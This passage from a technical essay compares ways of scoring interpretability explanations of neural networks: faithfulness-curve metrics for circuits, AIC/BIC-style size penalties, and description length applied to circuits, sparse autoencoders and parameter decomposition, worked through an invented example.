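| 2% to 10% (three sizes) | 13.5% | 30% |
| 20% and 50% | 60% | 21% |
| 100% | 25% | 9% |

A method could therefore fail completely at every size up to 1% and lose only 0.014 of CPR. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a real case of this in a subject-verb agreement task on the language model Qwen3-1.7B. They compare an early curve, in which even the smallest circuits reproduce some of the behavior, with a late one, in which f is zero until the circuit includes roughly 1% of the components and later rises above 1.

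| Curve | CPR | 1 − CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Late | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The late curve scores better on CPR and, by only 0.01, on CMD, while the early curve scores clearly better on CRS. CRS is the better measure for someone who wants a small explanation, because the late method gives no useful explanation at sizes a person could study in detail.

Overshoot can have an even larger effect on the ranking. Arora and colleagues' method, Matryoshka Attribution, leads the official MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. This means that its circuits on average favor the right answer several times as strongly as the network does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the method's released circuits on twelve combinations of model and task. The values of 1 − CMD summed to 1.0, or about 0.08 per combination, compared with a sum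 of 9.1 for their own method, JuntaLearner. Random circuits averaged about 0.28 in the original benchmark, although they were made of edges, while the circuits Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored were made of nodes.

The leaderboard result is still informative. On the same twelve combinations, Matryoshka Attribution also had a higher CRS for faithfulness than JuntaLearner, because its average curve rises earlier. It finds important components quickly, and its circuits also exaggerate the behavior.

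Whether to cap the curve depends on what the explanation is for. A circuit that omits GPT-2 small's Negative Name Mover Heads may overshoot, and CRS would score it as perfect. CMD is the only one of the three scores that counts the omission as an error. Arora and colleagues avoid overshoot differently, with a score called compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over a logarithmic scale of sizes. This share can't exceed 1, but it misses partial effects too small to change which answer ranks higher.

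### Trading faithfulness against the strength of a hypothesis

When an explanation is an algorithm rather than a list of parts, researchers can instead plot the trade-off between how many inputs it explains and how accurately it explains them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) makes this comparison. It measures accuracy by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps between two inputs that have the effect the algorithm predicts.

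The network is GPT-2 small, trained to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes. Each candidate algorithm is a causal model with one intermediate variable, P. In one model, P = X + Y and the output is P + Z, which represents the hypothesis that the network adds the first two numbers before the third. In another, P = X, which represents the hypothesis that the network has not yet added anything at that stage.

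Another model computes P = X + Y + Z and outputs P. It predicts that if P from a run on 1 + 2 + 3 replaces P in a run on 4 + 5 + 6, the network will answer 6. The network will do this whenever the swap carries over enough information to determine the answer, no matter how it adds. The model has no internal structure, since its only variable is the answer. It was perfectly accurate at all 12 layers, including early layers where the network had not yet added any numbers. Proposing this model is equivalent to offering the whole network as a circuit.

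The nontrivial models were accurate only at some layers. The network represented X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4, and only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, each model predicted the results of some swaps correctly and others incorrectly. An accuracy of 70%, for example, could mean that a model is mostly right or that it is misleading.

Pîslar and colleagues respond by letting different models explain different inputs. A combined model divides the inputs into groups and uses one causal model for each group, leaving the variables of the others inactive. Any input that no substantive model can explain goes to the trivial model. The strength of the hypothesis is then

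strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

The grouping procedure first records, for each causal model and each pair of inputs, whether swaps in both directions, one direction or neither give the predicted result. For each model, it then builds a group, starting with the inputs that do best across all pairs and adding more until the average accuracy would fall below a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest group to its model and repeats the process with the remaining inputs.

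The analysis of the addition task covered layer 7 and all 1,000 inputs. At thresholds from 0.9 to 1.0, combined models explained more inputs than any of their members alone. At 0.8 the difference disappeared. The second task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, the highlighted single models explained at most half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while some combinations explained 75% and one explained 88%. At a threshold of 0.8, every model explained all the inputs.

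That last result is a reason to distrust low thresholds. Models that make different claims about the network can't all be complete explanations, yet at a threshold of 0.8 they have the same strength. With only two possibilities, a wrong model will often predict the right answer by chance.

The procedure for combining models starts with the largest group of inputs that any single model can explain and only adds to it, so a combination should do at least as well as its best member. The important result is how much better it does. Strength also does not account for the length of the description that divides inputs into groups. A short rule such as "X is at most 3" could give the same strength as a list of several hundred separate inputs.

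In the invented example, this approach handles W correctly. If W contains no claim about what happens inside the network, its strength is 0, even though its coverage is complete. A would have a strength of 0.4 and B of 0.6, so B would still rank higher, because strength doesn't count the hundred extra edges.

### The price inside an average

A score for the whole curve still weighs size against faithfulness, and the scale used for size sets the weight. Suppose faithfulness rises by Δ when the circuit reaches a share s of the network, and stays at the new level. This adds Δ(1 − s) to CPR. Needing 2% of the network instead of 1% for the same gain therefore lowers CPR by Δ/100, as does needing 51% instead of 50%.

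On a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, the same gain adds Δ · log(1/s) / log(1000). Going from 1% to 2% lowers this amount by about Δ/10, and going from 50% to 51% lowers it by about Δ/350. A linear scale applies the same penalty to each added edge, while a logarithmic scale applies the same penalty to each doubling, so it penalizes the first few edges heavily and the last few hardly at all. Neither penalty follows from the data. An Akaike-style penalty on each added component also sets a trade-off between size and coverage, but does so explicitly.

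The price can decide between A and B. Suppose one method finds A at 20 edges and nothing better before the whole network, while another finds nothing until B at 120 edges. As a stand-in for f, take the share of the empty circuit's 1,000 nats of misfit that each candidate removes, which is 0.38 for A and 0.57 for B. Treating the curves as steps, the areas are:

| What the method finds before the whole network | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale, from 1 edge |
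|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| B only | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| A, then B | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The method that finds B does better on the linear scale, and the method that finds A does better on the logarithmic scale. A method that finds both does better than either of them on both scales. But its score is for the family of circuits as a whole, so a researcher who can publish only one explanation still has to choose between A and B.

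The choice of scale can also affect which circuits a method finds. Matryoshka Attribution learns its ranking of components by picking a circuit size at random at each training step and improving the circuit of that size. Arora and colleagues normally pick all sizes with equal probability, which matches the linear scale of CPR. When they picked small sizes more often, by sampling evenly on a logarithmic scale, the method overtook a gradient-based method on compactness, but its CPR fell.

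## Akaike-style penalties on each added component

A score can penalize size explicitly by adding a fixed amount for each component to an explanation's misfit. Statisticians have scored models this way since the 1970s, when Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much better a model fits the data used to build it than it fits new data. Some circuit searches now use a score of the same form. Akaike derived the size of his penalty under conditions that rarely hold when someone explains a neural network.

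### How fitting flatters a model

Suppose a population is exactly half female, and 57 people in a random sample of 100 are women. One model fixes the share of women at 50%. Another treats the share as a free parameter and sets it to 57%, the value that makes the sample most probable. The philosopher John Norton, who gives this example in *The Material Theory of Induction*, points out that 57% fits this sample better but would do worse over repeated samples.

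The likelihood L is the probability that a model gives to the observed data. Here the free parameter raises ln L by 0.98. Akaike showed that if we use ln L to forecast how a fitted model will do on new data, it is too high by about k on average, where k is the number of fitted parameters. His information criterion takes the excess back:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

The model with the lowest AIC is best. The factor of 2 is a historical convention, as Burnham and Anderson (2004) explain in *Multimodel Inference*. Half of AIC, k − ln L, is easier to read because each parameter then adds a penalty of 1 nat. Estimating the share of women from the data raises the log-likelihood by 0.98 nats and adds a penalty of 1, so the model that fixes the share at 50% has a slightly lower AIC. With 58 women in the sample, the gain would be 1.29 nats, and the model that estimates the share would have the lower AIC.

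The penalty comes from two effects of equal size. Let θ₀ be the true parameter values and θ̂ the fitted ones. The derivation in the University of Michigan's *AIC and BIC derivations* (2024) uses −2 ln L, called the deviance, which is lower for a better fit. On new data, the fitted values do worse than the true ones, and their extra deviance is about

n(θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ I(θ₀)(θ̂ − θ₀)

Here n is the sample size and I(θ₀) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the parameters move away from θ₀. In a large sample, the fitted values scatter around the true ones with covariance I(θ₀)⁻¹/n, so the expression behaves like a sum of k squared standard normal variables, with mean k. On the original data, the fitted values have a lower deviance than the true ones, by another k on average, so the deviance on the original data is 2k too low.

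A small case gives the same result exactly. Suppose we estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 by the average of n draws. The squared distances of the draws from the true mean add up to n on average. Their squared distances from the estimated mean add up to n − 1 on average, and those of n new draws from the same estimate add up to n + 1. The gap between the last two sums is 2 for the one estimated parameter.

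### BIC and its different aim

The Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, has a penalty that grows with the sample:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Half of BIC includes a penalty of (ln n)/2 nats for each parameter. This penalty is 2.3 nats when n = 100, so BIC would favor the fixed 50% until the sample contained 61 women.

BIC approximates each model's probability given the data, assuming all the models were equally probable beforehand. As the sample grows, it converges on the smallest of the models closest to the truth. AIC instead estimates which model will predict best when fitted to a sample of size n. A larger sample can support more parameters, so the best-predicting model can grow with n. Burnham and Anderson think AIC suits cases with a few large effects and a long tail of smaller ones, while BIC does well when there are only a few large effects. They consider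 the long tail more realistic for most data. A network in which nearly every edge matters slightly would also have such a tail.

### Does AIC justify simplicity in general?

Philosophers took an interest in AIC because it seemed to explain why scientists should prefer simpler theories. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, Forster and Sober (1994) argue that Akaike's result lets data support the choice between fitting a straight line and a wavy curve, by estimating how accurately each kind of curve will predict. On the traditional view, data can't settle this choice, so it depends on prior probabilities, simplicity or background theory.

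They also apply the idea to unified and ad hoc theories. A theory that uses one constant for both falling apples and the orbiting moon has one parameter fewer than two separate theories with a constant each. If both options fit about equally well, the unified theory has the better AIC. An ad hoc repair adds a parameter, so it must improve the fit by more than 1 nat to be worth making.

Candidate A in the invented example benefits in the same way. Its four circuits share edges, which cuts their total from 60 to 20 and lowers A's penalty by 40 nats if the penalty is 1 nat per edge. A gets no other credit for being unified, so a rival can cancel this advantage by fitting 40 nats better.

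Norton replies that Forster and Sober draw too general a lesson. AIC solves the specific problem of finding a true relation that random noise obscures. Its derivation doesn't assume that nature is simple, and it produces a correction for particular conditions rather than a general principle. Forster and Sober extend the lesson to the choice between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy, but Norton says the appeal to simplicity there doesn't depend essentially on noise.

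Norton also stresses that the derivation assumes the truth lies within the model. Takeuchi's later criterion drops this assumption and replaces k with a quantity estimated from the data, which Burnham and Anderson report is often close to k. The objection about noise is harder to answer, and it applies directly to neural networks.

### The same form in interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use a penalized score to define what the physicist David Deutsch calls a hard-to-vary explanation. By their definition, an explanation E qualifies when no small edit to it would raise the score

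hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data, and k(E) measures E's complexity, for example as the length of the shortest program that generates E. If k counted fitted parameters, this would be half of AIC with the sign reversed.

If k counts edges instead, a circuit is hard to vary with respect to one-edge changes when adding any missing edge would improve the fit by at most 1 nat and removing any existing edge would worsen the fit by at least 1 nat. A and B could both meet this definition, since it compares an explanation only with close variants of itself. Choosing between them would require comparing their values of hv.

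Some circuit searches minimize a similar score. They give each component a gate between 0 (ablated) and 1 (kept) and adjust all the gates by gradient descent. As Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) recount in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, engineers first learned such masks, over a model's parameters, to make models more efficient. In circuit discovery, the quantity to minimize is usually

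misfit + λ × size

The person running the search chooses λ. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), for example, measures misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and size by the average gate value. It includes the size penalty to prevent the trivial solution of keeping the entire model.

Readers need a method's whole formula, not just its λ, to know how heavily it penalizes size. With λ = 1, each added component incurs a penalty of about 0.001 nats per prompt if size is the average gate value over 1,024 components, but 1 nat if size is the number of open gates. Haider and colleagues multiply the misfit terms by 1 − λ and a sum over the gates by λ, so relative to the misfit terms, their penalty per node is λ/(1 − λ) times the penalty for one gate.

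Other methods set a target size, which then determines the penalty on each component. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) requires the search to remove at least a chosen share of edges, and minimizes misfit within that limit. However, a sparsity target doesn't always match the final size. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) used some targets above 1, which would mean removing more edges than the network has. It treats these targets as optimizer settings and reports how many edges remain after rounding the gates. Rounding also matters for λ penalties. If size is the average gate value, 100 gates at 0.1 receive the same penalty as 10 fully open ones, although the optimizer may be using all 100.

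### Scoring the three candidates

The misfit in the invented example can stand in for −ln L. If we sampled one next word from the network for each prompt, a circuit's −ln L would on average equal its total divergence from the network plus a constant that is the same for every circuit. Apart from that constant, half of AIC is then misfit + k, and half of BIC is misfit + (k/2) ln n, where k is, for now, the number of edges. Because the misfit is a total over prompts, it is ten times as large with 10,000 prompts as with 1,000.

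| Score (lower is better) | Prompts | A | B | W | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit + k | 1,000 | 640 | 550 | 1,024 | B |
| Misfit + (k/2) ln n | 1,000 | 689 | 844 | 3,537 | A |
| Misfit + k | 10,000 | 6,220 | 4,420 | 1,024 | W |
| Misfit + (k/2) ln n | 10,000 | 6,292 | 4,853 | 4,716 | W |

With 1,000 prompts, both criteria reject the whole network. Even the empty circuit, which scores 1,000, beats W.

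AIC and BIC disagree about A and B, both by large margins. A's AIC is 180 above B's, and Burnham and Anderson say that a model whose AIC is more than 10 above the best has essentially no support. B's BIC is about 311 above A's, which on a common reading of BIC would be overwhelming evidence for A. The size of these margins doesn't show that either criterion suits the problem.

### Why more prompts favor the whole network

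In the table, W has the best score at 10,000 prompts, although the network and the candidates haven't changed. Misfit grows in proportion to the number of prompts, while the AIC penalty stays the same and the BIC penalty grows only logarithmically. Per prompt, the penalty for each edge is 1/n nats under AIC and (ln n)/2n under BIC, and both shrink toward zero as n grows. With misfit + k, A is the best of the three candidates up to about 530 prompts, then B up to about 2,100, and W beyond that. With half of BIC, the best candidate changes at about 2,000 and 9,600 prompts.

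Friedman and Yakhini (1996), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Bayesian Networks*, describe the same effect in Bayesian networks, which model how variables depend on each other. Without a penalty, maximizing likelihood selects the graph that connects every pair of variables. A constant penalty like AIC's soon becomes negligible, because the fit term grows linearly with sample size.

In statistics, the penalty should usually matter less as the sample grows, because it guards against mistaking noise for structure and the noise averages out. But a circuit's misfit contains little noise, because a researcher can read the network's predicted probabilities exactly, without sampling any words. The choice of prompts still adds some noise, but researchers can reduce it by generating more prompts from a template or running the network on more text, though this takes more computing time.

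The number of prompts therefore depends mainly on the researcher's budget. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* used 200 training prompts for the Mary-and-John task, while *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* used a discovery set of 13,000 examples for one of its searches. In the invented example, A would score better than B and W on both criteria with 200 prompts, but W would score best on both with 13,000.

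BIC selects W because it is designed to select the smallest model that comes closest to the truth. The truth here is the network's own behavior, and only W matches it exactly. At best, BIC would remove edges that have no effect on any of the ten behaviors.

A penalty's effect lasts only if the penalty grows at least in proportion to the number of prompts. Friedman and Yakhini also consider penalties that grow as a power of the sample size, n^α. With α = 1, each edge adds a constant penalty per prompt. A statistician would normally avoid this, since the method might keep choosing a model that is too simple no matter how much data there is. Someone explaining a network has to accept such a simplification, because the exact model is the network itself.

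Learned masks usually have a constant penalty of this kind. If training averages the misfit over prompts and λ stays fixed, doubling the number of prompts doesn't reduce the penalty on an edge relative to the misfit. This makes λ better suited to explanations than AIC's penalty, but it also means that Akaike's derivation can't justify the value of λ.

### Edges are not fitted parameters

The scores above also treated each edge as a fitted parameter. But a circuit normally keeps the network's original weights, so a search that returns 20 edges has fitted no continuous parameters. If k counted only those parameters, it would be zero for A, B and W, and AIC would rank them by misfit alone.

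The search can still overfit because it uses the data to choose which edges to keep. A network with 1,024 edges has 2^1024 subgraphs, about 10^308, and some will do well on a particular set of prompts by luck. Burnham and Anderson think it unreasonable to fit more than a million models to samples of 60 to 200, and they object to comparing even hundreds or thousands of models unless the work is exploratory or prediction is the only aim.

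In 1998, the statistician Jianming Ye proposed measuring this flexibility with generalized degrees of freedom, the sum of how much each fitted value would move, on average, relative to a small change in the corresponding observation. In ordinary linear regression with a fixed set of predictors, this total is the number of fitted coefficients. Using the data to select predictors can make it much larger. Suppose a researcher has 1,024 uncorrelated predictors, all useless, and keeps only the one that fits best. The final model has one coefficient but about 12 generalized degrees of freedom, because the search picked whichever predictor happened to match the noise most closely.

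The number of edges might overstate or understate how much a search overfits. It might be too high for a search that tries only a few large, hand-picked circuits, which has little freedom to overfit, and too low for a search over all subgraphs, which has a lot of freedom even if it returns a single edge. Description length instead accounts for selection by counting the bits needed to specify the chosen edges.

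We can measure the overfitting directly on fresh prompts. Suppose A has a misfit of 0.62 nats per prompt on the 1,000 prompts used to find it, and 0.70 on new ones. The difference of 0.08 adds up to 80 nats over 1,000 prompts. Misfit + k allows for only 20 nats, but the search has overfitted as much as we would expect from a model with 80 fitted parameters.

Some explanations do contain fitted parameters, such as a map from activations to an algorithm's variables or a dictionary of learned features. Counting parameters can still mislead here, because neural networks violate the regularity conditions behind AIC and BIC. The derivation above assumes that one setting of the parameters is best and that the likelihood falls in every direction away from it. In the model y = abx, all pairs of a and b with the same product give identical predictions, so the data can determine only the product of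 the two parameters. Neural networks have many such redundancies. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, for instance, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output.

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models like these. In the large-sample formula behind BIC, it replaces k/2 with a learning coefficient that depends on the shape of the set of best parameter settings. The coefficient is k/2 in regular models and often smaller in singular ones. A penalty based on the raw parameter count can therefore be too severe for a large learned map.

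Even where the regularity conditions hold, AIC needs a large sample relative to the number of parameters. Burnham and Anderson recommend a corrected version, AICc, unless n is more than about 40 times the largest k:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

If each of W's 1,024 edges counts as a parameter, ordinary AIC would require about 41,000 prompts, but W gets the better score with far fewer. With 1,000 prompts, the small-sample correction is meaningless because n − k − 1 is −25, so the formula would subtract about 84,000 from W's score and favor it for having too many parameters.

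### Choosing a price for a purpose

Testing on held-out prompts guards against overfitting better than counting parameters does, because the test doesn't depend on how the search worked. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* used 200 prompts for training, another 200 for validation and another 36,084 for testing. Researchers who use the validation prompts to choose λ or the sparsity target need a separate test set, because that choice can overfit too. But W has no misfit on held-out prompts either, so a researcher who wants a small explanation still needs a penalty on size.

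Lowd and Domingos (2008), in *Learning Arithmetic Circuits*, set such a price for a practical reason. Their circuits are not parts of a neural network. An arithmetic circuit is a graph of additions and multiplications that computes probabilities, and the time it needs to answer a question is proportional to its number of edges. They trained these circuits to maximize

log-likelihood − k_e × (number of edges) − k_p × (number of parameters)

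The penalty k_p guards against overfitting, while k_e penalizes the computation needed to use the circuit. On records of visits to Microsoft's website, a standard method without a penalty for computation fitted new data slightly better, with a log-likelihood of −9.69 per example against −9.85. But answering a question took about a tenth of a second with the arithmetic circuits and almost two seconds with the fastest approximate procedure tested on the standard model. The circuits' answers were also more accurate in most tests, because they were exact for the model the circuits represented.

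Lowd and Domingos chose both penalties by how well the resulting models fit validation data. They tried values of k_e from 0.01 to 1, and the lowest, 0.01 and 0.02, gave the best fit, as they had expected. Fit alone gives little reason to prefer a smaller circuit, so validation data can't determine how much speed is worth, or how much a shorter explanation is worth to a reader.

For explanations, a researcher can report which candidate wins at each price. In the invented example, the results are as follows:

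| Price per edge (nats per prompt) | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Below 0.00048 | W |
| 0.00048 to 0.0019 | B |
| 0.0019 to 0.015 | A |
| 0.015 to 0.095 | The single edge that puts "York" after "New" |
| Above 0.095 | The empty circuit |

With 1,000 prompts, the penalty for each added component is 0.001 under half of AIC and about 0.0035 under half of BIC, which is why the two criteria give different results for A and B.

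The choice between A and B depends on how the circuit will be used. B has 100 more edges than A and 0.19 nats less misfit per prompt, so it gives the network's predicted words about 21% more probability on a geometric average. A researcher who plans to study every edge by hand may decide that this improvement doesn't justify the extra edges. If a program will use the circuit to predict the network's behavior, the extra edges may add almost no work, and B is then the better choice.

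A fixed penalty per edge also excludes some reasonable compromises. Suppose a third candidate has 60 edges and a misfit of 0.55 nats per prompt. It is smaller than B and more faithful than A, so it belongs on the Pareto frontier with them, but no penalty gives it the best score. At 0.0019 nats per edge, where A and B tie at 0.658, it scores 0.664, and at any other penalty its score is worse than A's or B's by a wider margin. Someone who can study at most 80 edges would prefer it to A, so a researcher with a firm size limit should apply that limit directly instead of looking for a penalty that produces it.

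## Measuring an explanation in bits

A penalty on each edge requires someone to decide how much misfit an edge is worth. Description length avoids this decision by measuring size and misfit in the same unit. Imagine sending a colleague a file that describes what a network does. The file contains an explanation, followed by corrections for the places where the explanation gets the network wrong. Its length in bits is

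L(E) + L(data | E)

where L(E) is the length of the explanation and L(data | E) is the length of the corrections. This is a two-part code, and the minimum description length (MDL) principle recommends the explanation with the shortest total. A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections, while a copy of the network is long and needs none.

The length of a circuit's corrections is its misfit, which is how much longer, on average, a message of words sampled from the network is when its code uses the circuit's predictions instead of the network's. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so A's misfit of 620 nats is 894 bits and B's misfit of 430 nats is 620 bits.

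The explanation has to specify which edges are in the circuit. There are (1,024 choose k) ways to pick k edges, so specifying one set takes log₂(1,024 choose k) bits. This comes to 139 bits for A's 20 edges and 529 bits for B's 120. W takes 0 bits because there is only one way to include every edge. The receiver also needs to know k, which adds the same amount, about 10 bits, to every candidate.

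The number of bits needed to name a circuit also reflects how many circuits the researcher chose from, which a parameter count does not. If the researcher had considered only 1,000 hand-picked circuits, naming one would take 10 bits, whatever its size.

### What the receiver already knows

Which explanation wins depends on whether the receiver already has the network's weights. If not, the sender must also transmit the content of each edge, at 8 bits per edge in this example.

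| Bits, with 1,000 prompts | A | B | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the edges | 139 | 529 | 0 |
| Correcting the errors | 894 | 620 | 0 |
| **Total if the receiver has the weights** | 1,033 | 1,149 | 0 |
| Content of the edges, at 8 bits each | 160 | 960 | 8,192 |
| **Total if the receiver lacks the weights** | 1,193 | 2,109 | 8,192 |

If the receiver has the weights, using the whole network as the explanation takes almost no bits, because the sender only has to write "run all of it". A and B, by contrast, require a list of edges and corrections for the errors caused by leaving out the other edges. The number of bits needed to name the edges is also a poor measure of a circuit's size by itself. A circuit with 1,004 edges takes the same 139 bits as one with 20, because the sender can name the 20 missing edges instead. The number of bits peaks at 1,019, for a circuit with 512 edges.

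For a receiver without the weights, A gives the shortest message. It is also shorter than the messages for the single edge that puts "York" after "New" (1,324 bits) and the empty circuit (1,443 bits). The figure of 8 bits for the content of an edge is arbitrary, but W would give a shorter message than A only if that content took about 1 bit or less. Sharing edges among A's four circuits saves about 507 bits compared with naming and sending 60 separate edges.

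The receiver without the weights is a better stand-in for someone who wants to understand the network. Anyone can download an open model's weights without knowing how the model works, and a person who studies a circuit still has to learn what each edge does.

Even with this receiver, the result depends on the number of prompts, as it does with AIC and BIC. At 8 bits per edge, A is the shortest of the three from a few hundred prompts to about 4,300, B from there to about 10,800, and W after that.

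### Counting bits instead of active features

The same reasoning applies to sparse autoencoders, which learn dictionaries of features. Researchers usually train them to reconstruct activations with few features active at a time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, pointed out that this goal favors ever larger dictionaries. In the extreme case, the dictionary has a separate entry for every input, so each input activates only one feature and the dictionary has merely memorized the data.

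They proposed counting bits instead. The sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, and the receiver uses the dictionary to rebuild the activations. If L₀ features out of D are active, the message takes at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where B is the number of bits for each feature's strength and log₂ D is the number needed to name the feature. A larger dictionary usually allows fewer active features, but each one takes longer to name.

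Ayonrinde and his co-authors illustrated this with GPT-2. A published autoencoder for one layer had 25,000 features, with 65 active on average. With 7 bits for each active feature's strength, it needed 1,405 bits per token (a word or part of a word). Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits. For a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, they give 13,993 bits, but they appear to have multiplied 7 by 1,999 where their formula adds them, which gives about 2,006. The autoencoder still has the shortest code, but its lead over this extreme dictionary is much smaller. As they acknowledge, the comparison also favors the autoencoder because it captured only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lost nothing.

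These figures leave out the dictionary, on the grounds that the sender transmits it only once. This is reasonable for the ordinary autoencoder, whose dictionary contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The saving over raw activations would exceed that after about 39,000 tokens. The extreme dictionary would have about 10^602 entries, and no amount of data could offset the bits needed to send it. Assuming that the receiver already has the dictionary therefore hides the main reason to reject the extreme one, which is its size.

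Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different widths on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and compared those with the same reconstruction error on test images. They rounded the feature strengths to about 5 bits, which barely changed the error, and computed the description length from how often each value occurred. Narrow autoencoders with many active features learned small fragments of digits, while very wide ones learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from an autoencoder of intermediate width, whose features resembled pen strokes that several digits could share. This is only modest evidence about language models, because the researchers judged the features by looking at samples and digits divide obviously into strokes.

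Counting bits also limits feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. Suppose an autoencoder can either represent "red" and "triangle" with separate features, or add a third feature for "red triangle" and use the other two only when red or triangle occurs alone. Both options reconstruct the activations equally well, but the third feature always lowers the average number of active features, because a red triangle then activates one feature instead of two.

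The number of bits depends on how often the two properties occur together. If each has a probability of 10% and they are independent, the two-feature code takes 0.938 bits per input and the three-feature code takes 0.954. If they occur together 8% of the time, the three-feature code takes 0.685 bits. A description-length criterion therefore favors adding the combined feature only when the combination is common enough to shorten the code.

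### How sparsity penalties distort features

More recent work has found that penalizing active features can change what they mean. The best-studied case is feature absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a general feature for female names and a specific feature for "Lily". Activating both on "Lily" is redundant, so training pushes the general feature toward "female name except for Lily". A researcher looking at the general feature's strongest activations would probably miss the exception.

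To detect such gaps, researchers train a simple classifier to recognize a property, such as the first letter of a word, and find the features that best track that property. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes how they then look for words that the classifier gets right but those features miss. If another feature is active on such a word and points in nearly the same direction as the classifier, that feature has absorbed the case.

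Absorption can be the best solution to the training objective, so better optimization won't necessarily remove it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) recounts an earlier proof by Chanin and colleagues that absorption lowers the loss when a specific feature is active only if a general one is. In the paper's own theory, overlapping features in a hierarchy are generally unstable, and absorption stabilizes them by making them mutually exclusive.

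A strong penalty can also erase the specific features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this outcome, in which apple, banana and pear collapse into a single "fruit" direction. If k specific features are active together and α measures how much each differs from the shared direction, the collapsed version has the lower loss when the penalty λ per active feature exceeds

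α²k / (k − 1)

At this threshold, saving k − 1 penalties begins to outweigh a reconstruction error of α²k. With three fruits, the threshold is 1.5α². In tests on synthetic data, the collapse occurred within 15% of the predicted penalty in all 30 settings. We can't use the formula to find which penalties are too strong for a real language model, because we don't know k and α for its concepts in advance.

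The common L1 penalty also makes activations systematically too small, because it is proportional to their strength. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) notes that later designs changed the mechanism for this reason. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, while top-k autoencoders drop the penalty and keep a set number of features. Both designs correct the shrinkage but not absorption, which results from limiting how many features are active.

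Switching from counts to bits doesn't prevent absorption either, unless the code can represent a hierarchy. Suppose 20% of inputs mention animals and half of those mention birds. Ayonrinde and colleagues' formulas give the following lengths:

| Features | How the code sends them | Average active features | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird" | Independently | 0.3 | 1.191 |
| "Animal except bird" and "bird" | Independently | 0.2 | 0.938 |
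| "Animal" and "bird" | "Bird" only when "animal" is active | 0.3 | 0.922 |

If the code sends each feature independently, absorption gives the shorter message. The intact hierarchy gives the shortest message only when the code uses the fact that every bird is an animal. Counting active features can't show this advantage, because the intact hierarchy has more of them under any code.

### Dividing the weights into parts

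Autoencoders describe a network's activations, but a researcher may want a short description of the mechanisms that produce them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's weights into components. Each component is a full set of weights, mostly close to zero, and the components add up to the original network's weights.

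Three losses guide the training:

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.
- The minimality loss requires a few components to reproduce the network's output on each input. APD estimates from gradients which components matter most for the input, runs only those, and penalizes any difference in the output.
- The simplicity loss favors components of low rank. A matrix of rank 1 reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output, while higher ranks handle more directions.

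Braun and colleagues derived these losses from description length. Ideally, the cost for each input would be the sum, over its active components, of

log₂ C + α × rank

where C is the total number of components, log₂ C is the cost of naming one, and α is the cost of each unit of rank. With α = 0, the shortest description merges everything into one component, which is the whole network. This is the free explanation that W provides for a receiver who has the weights. A very large α breaks every component into pieces of rank 1. The researcher chooses α, so this choice determines how finely the method divides the network.

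Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network stored 40 features in 10 dimensions. APD recovered a component for each feature, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 to the true direction (1 is a perfect match), but the components were about 6% too small. Another network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and APD found a component for each function even though the functions shared neurons. Some components also computed part of a second function, more often when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

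The number of active components was hard to set. The 100-function network needed one function per input on average. When APD used 1.28 components per input, it spread some functions over several components. When it used exactly one, it split fewer functions, but more components combined two functions. APD was also too sensitive to its settings and too computationally demanding to use on real models. Rank also depends on how a network's layers are arranged, so the same computation could count as more complex if it spans two layers.

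### Decomposing a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, splits the weight matrices of a small language model into rank-1 pieces. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces available to the method, about 10,000 were in use after training, and an average of 205 mattered at each token.

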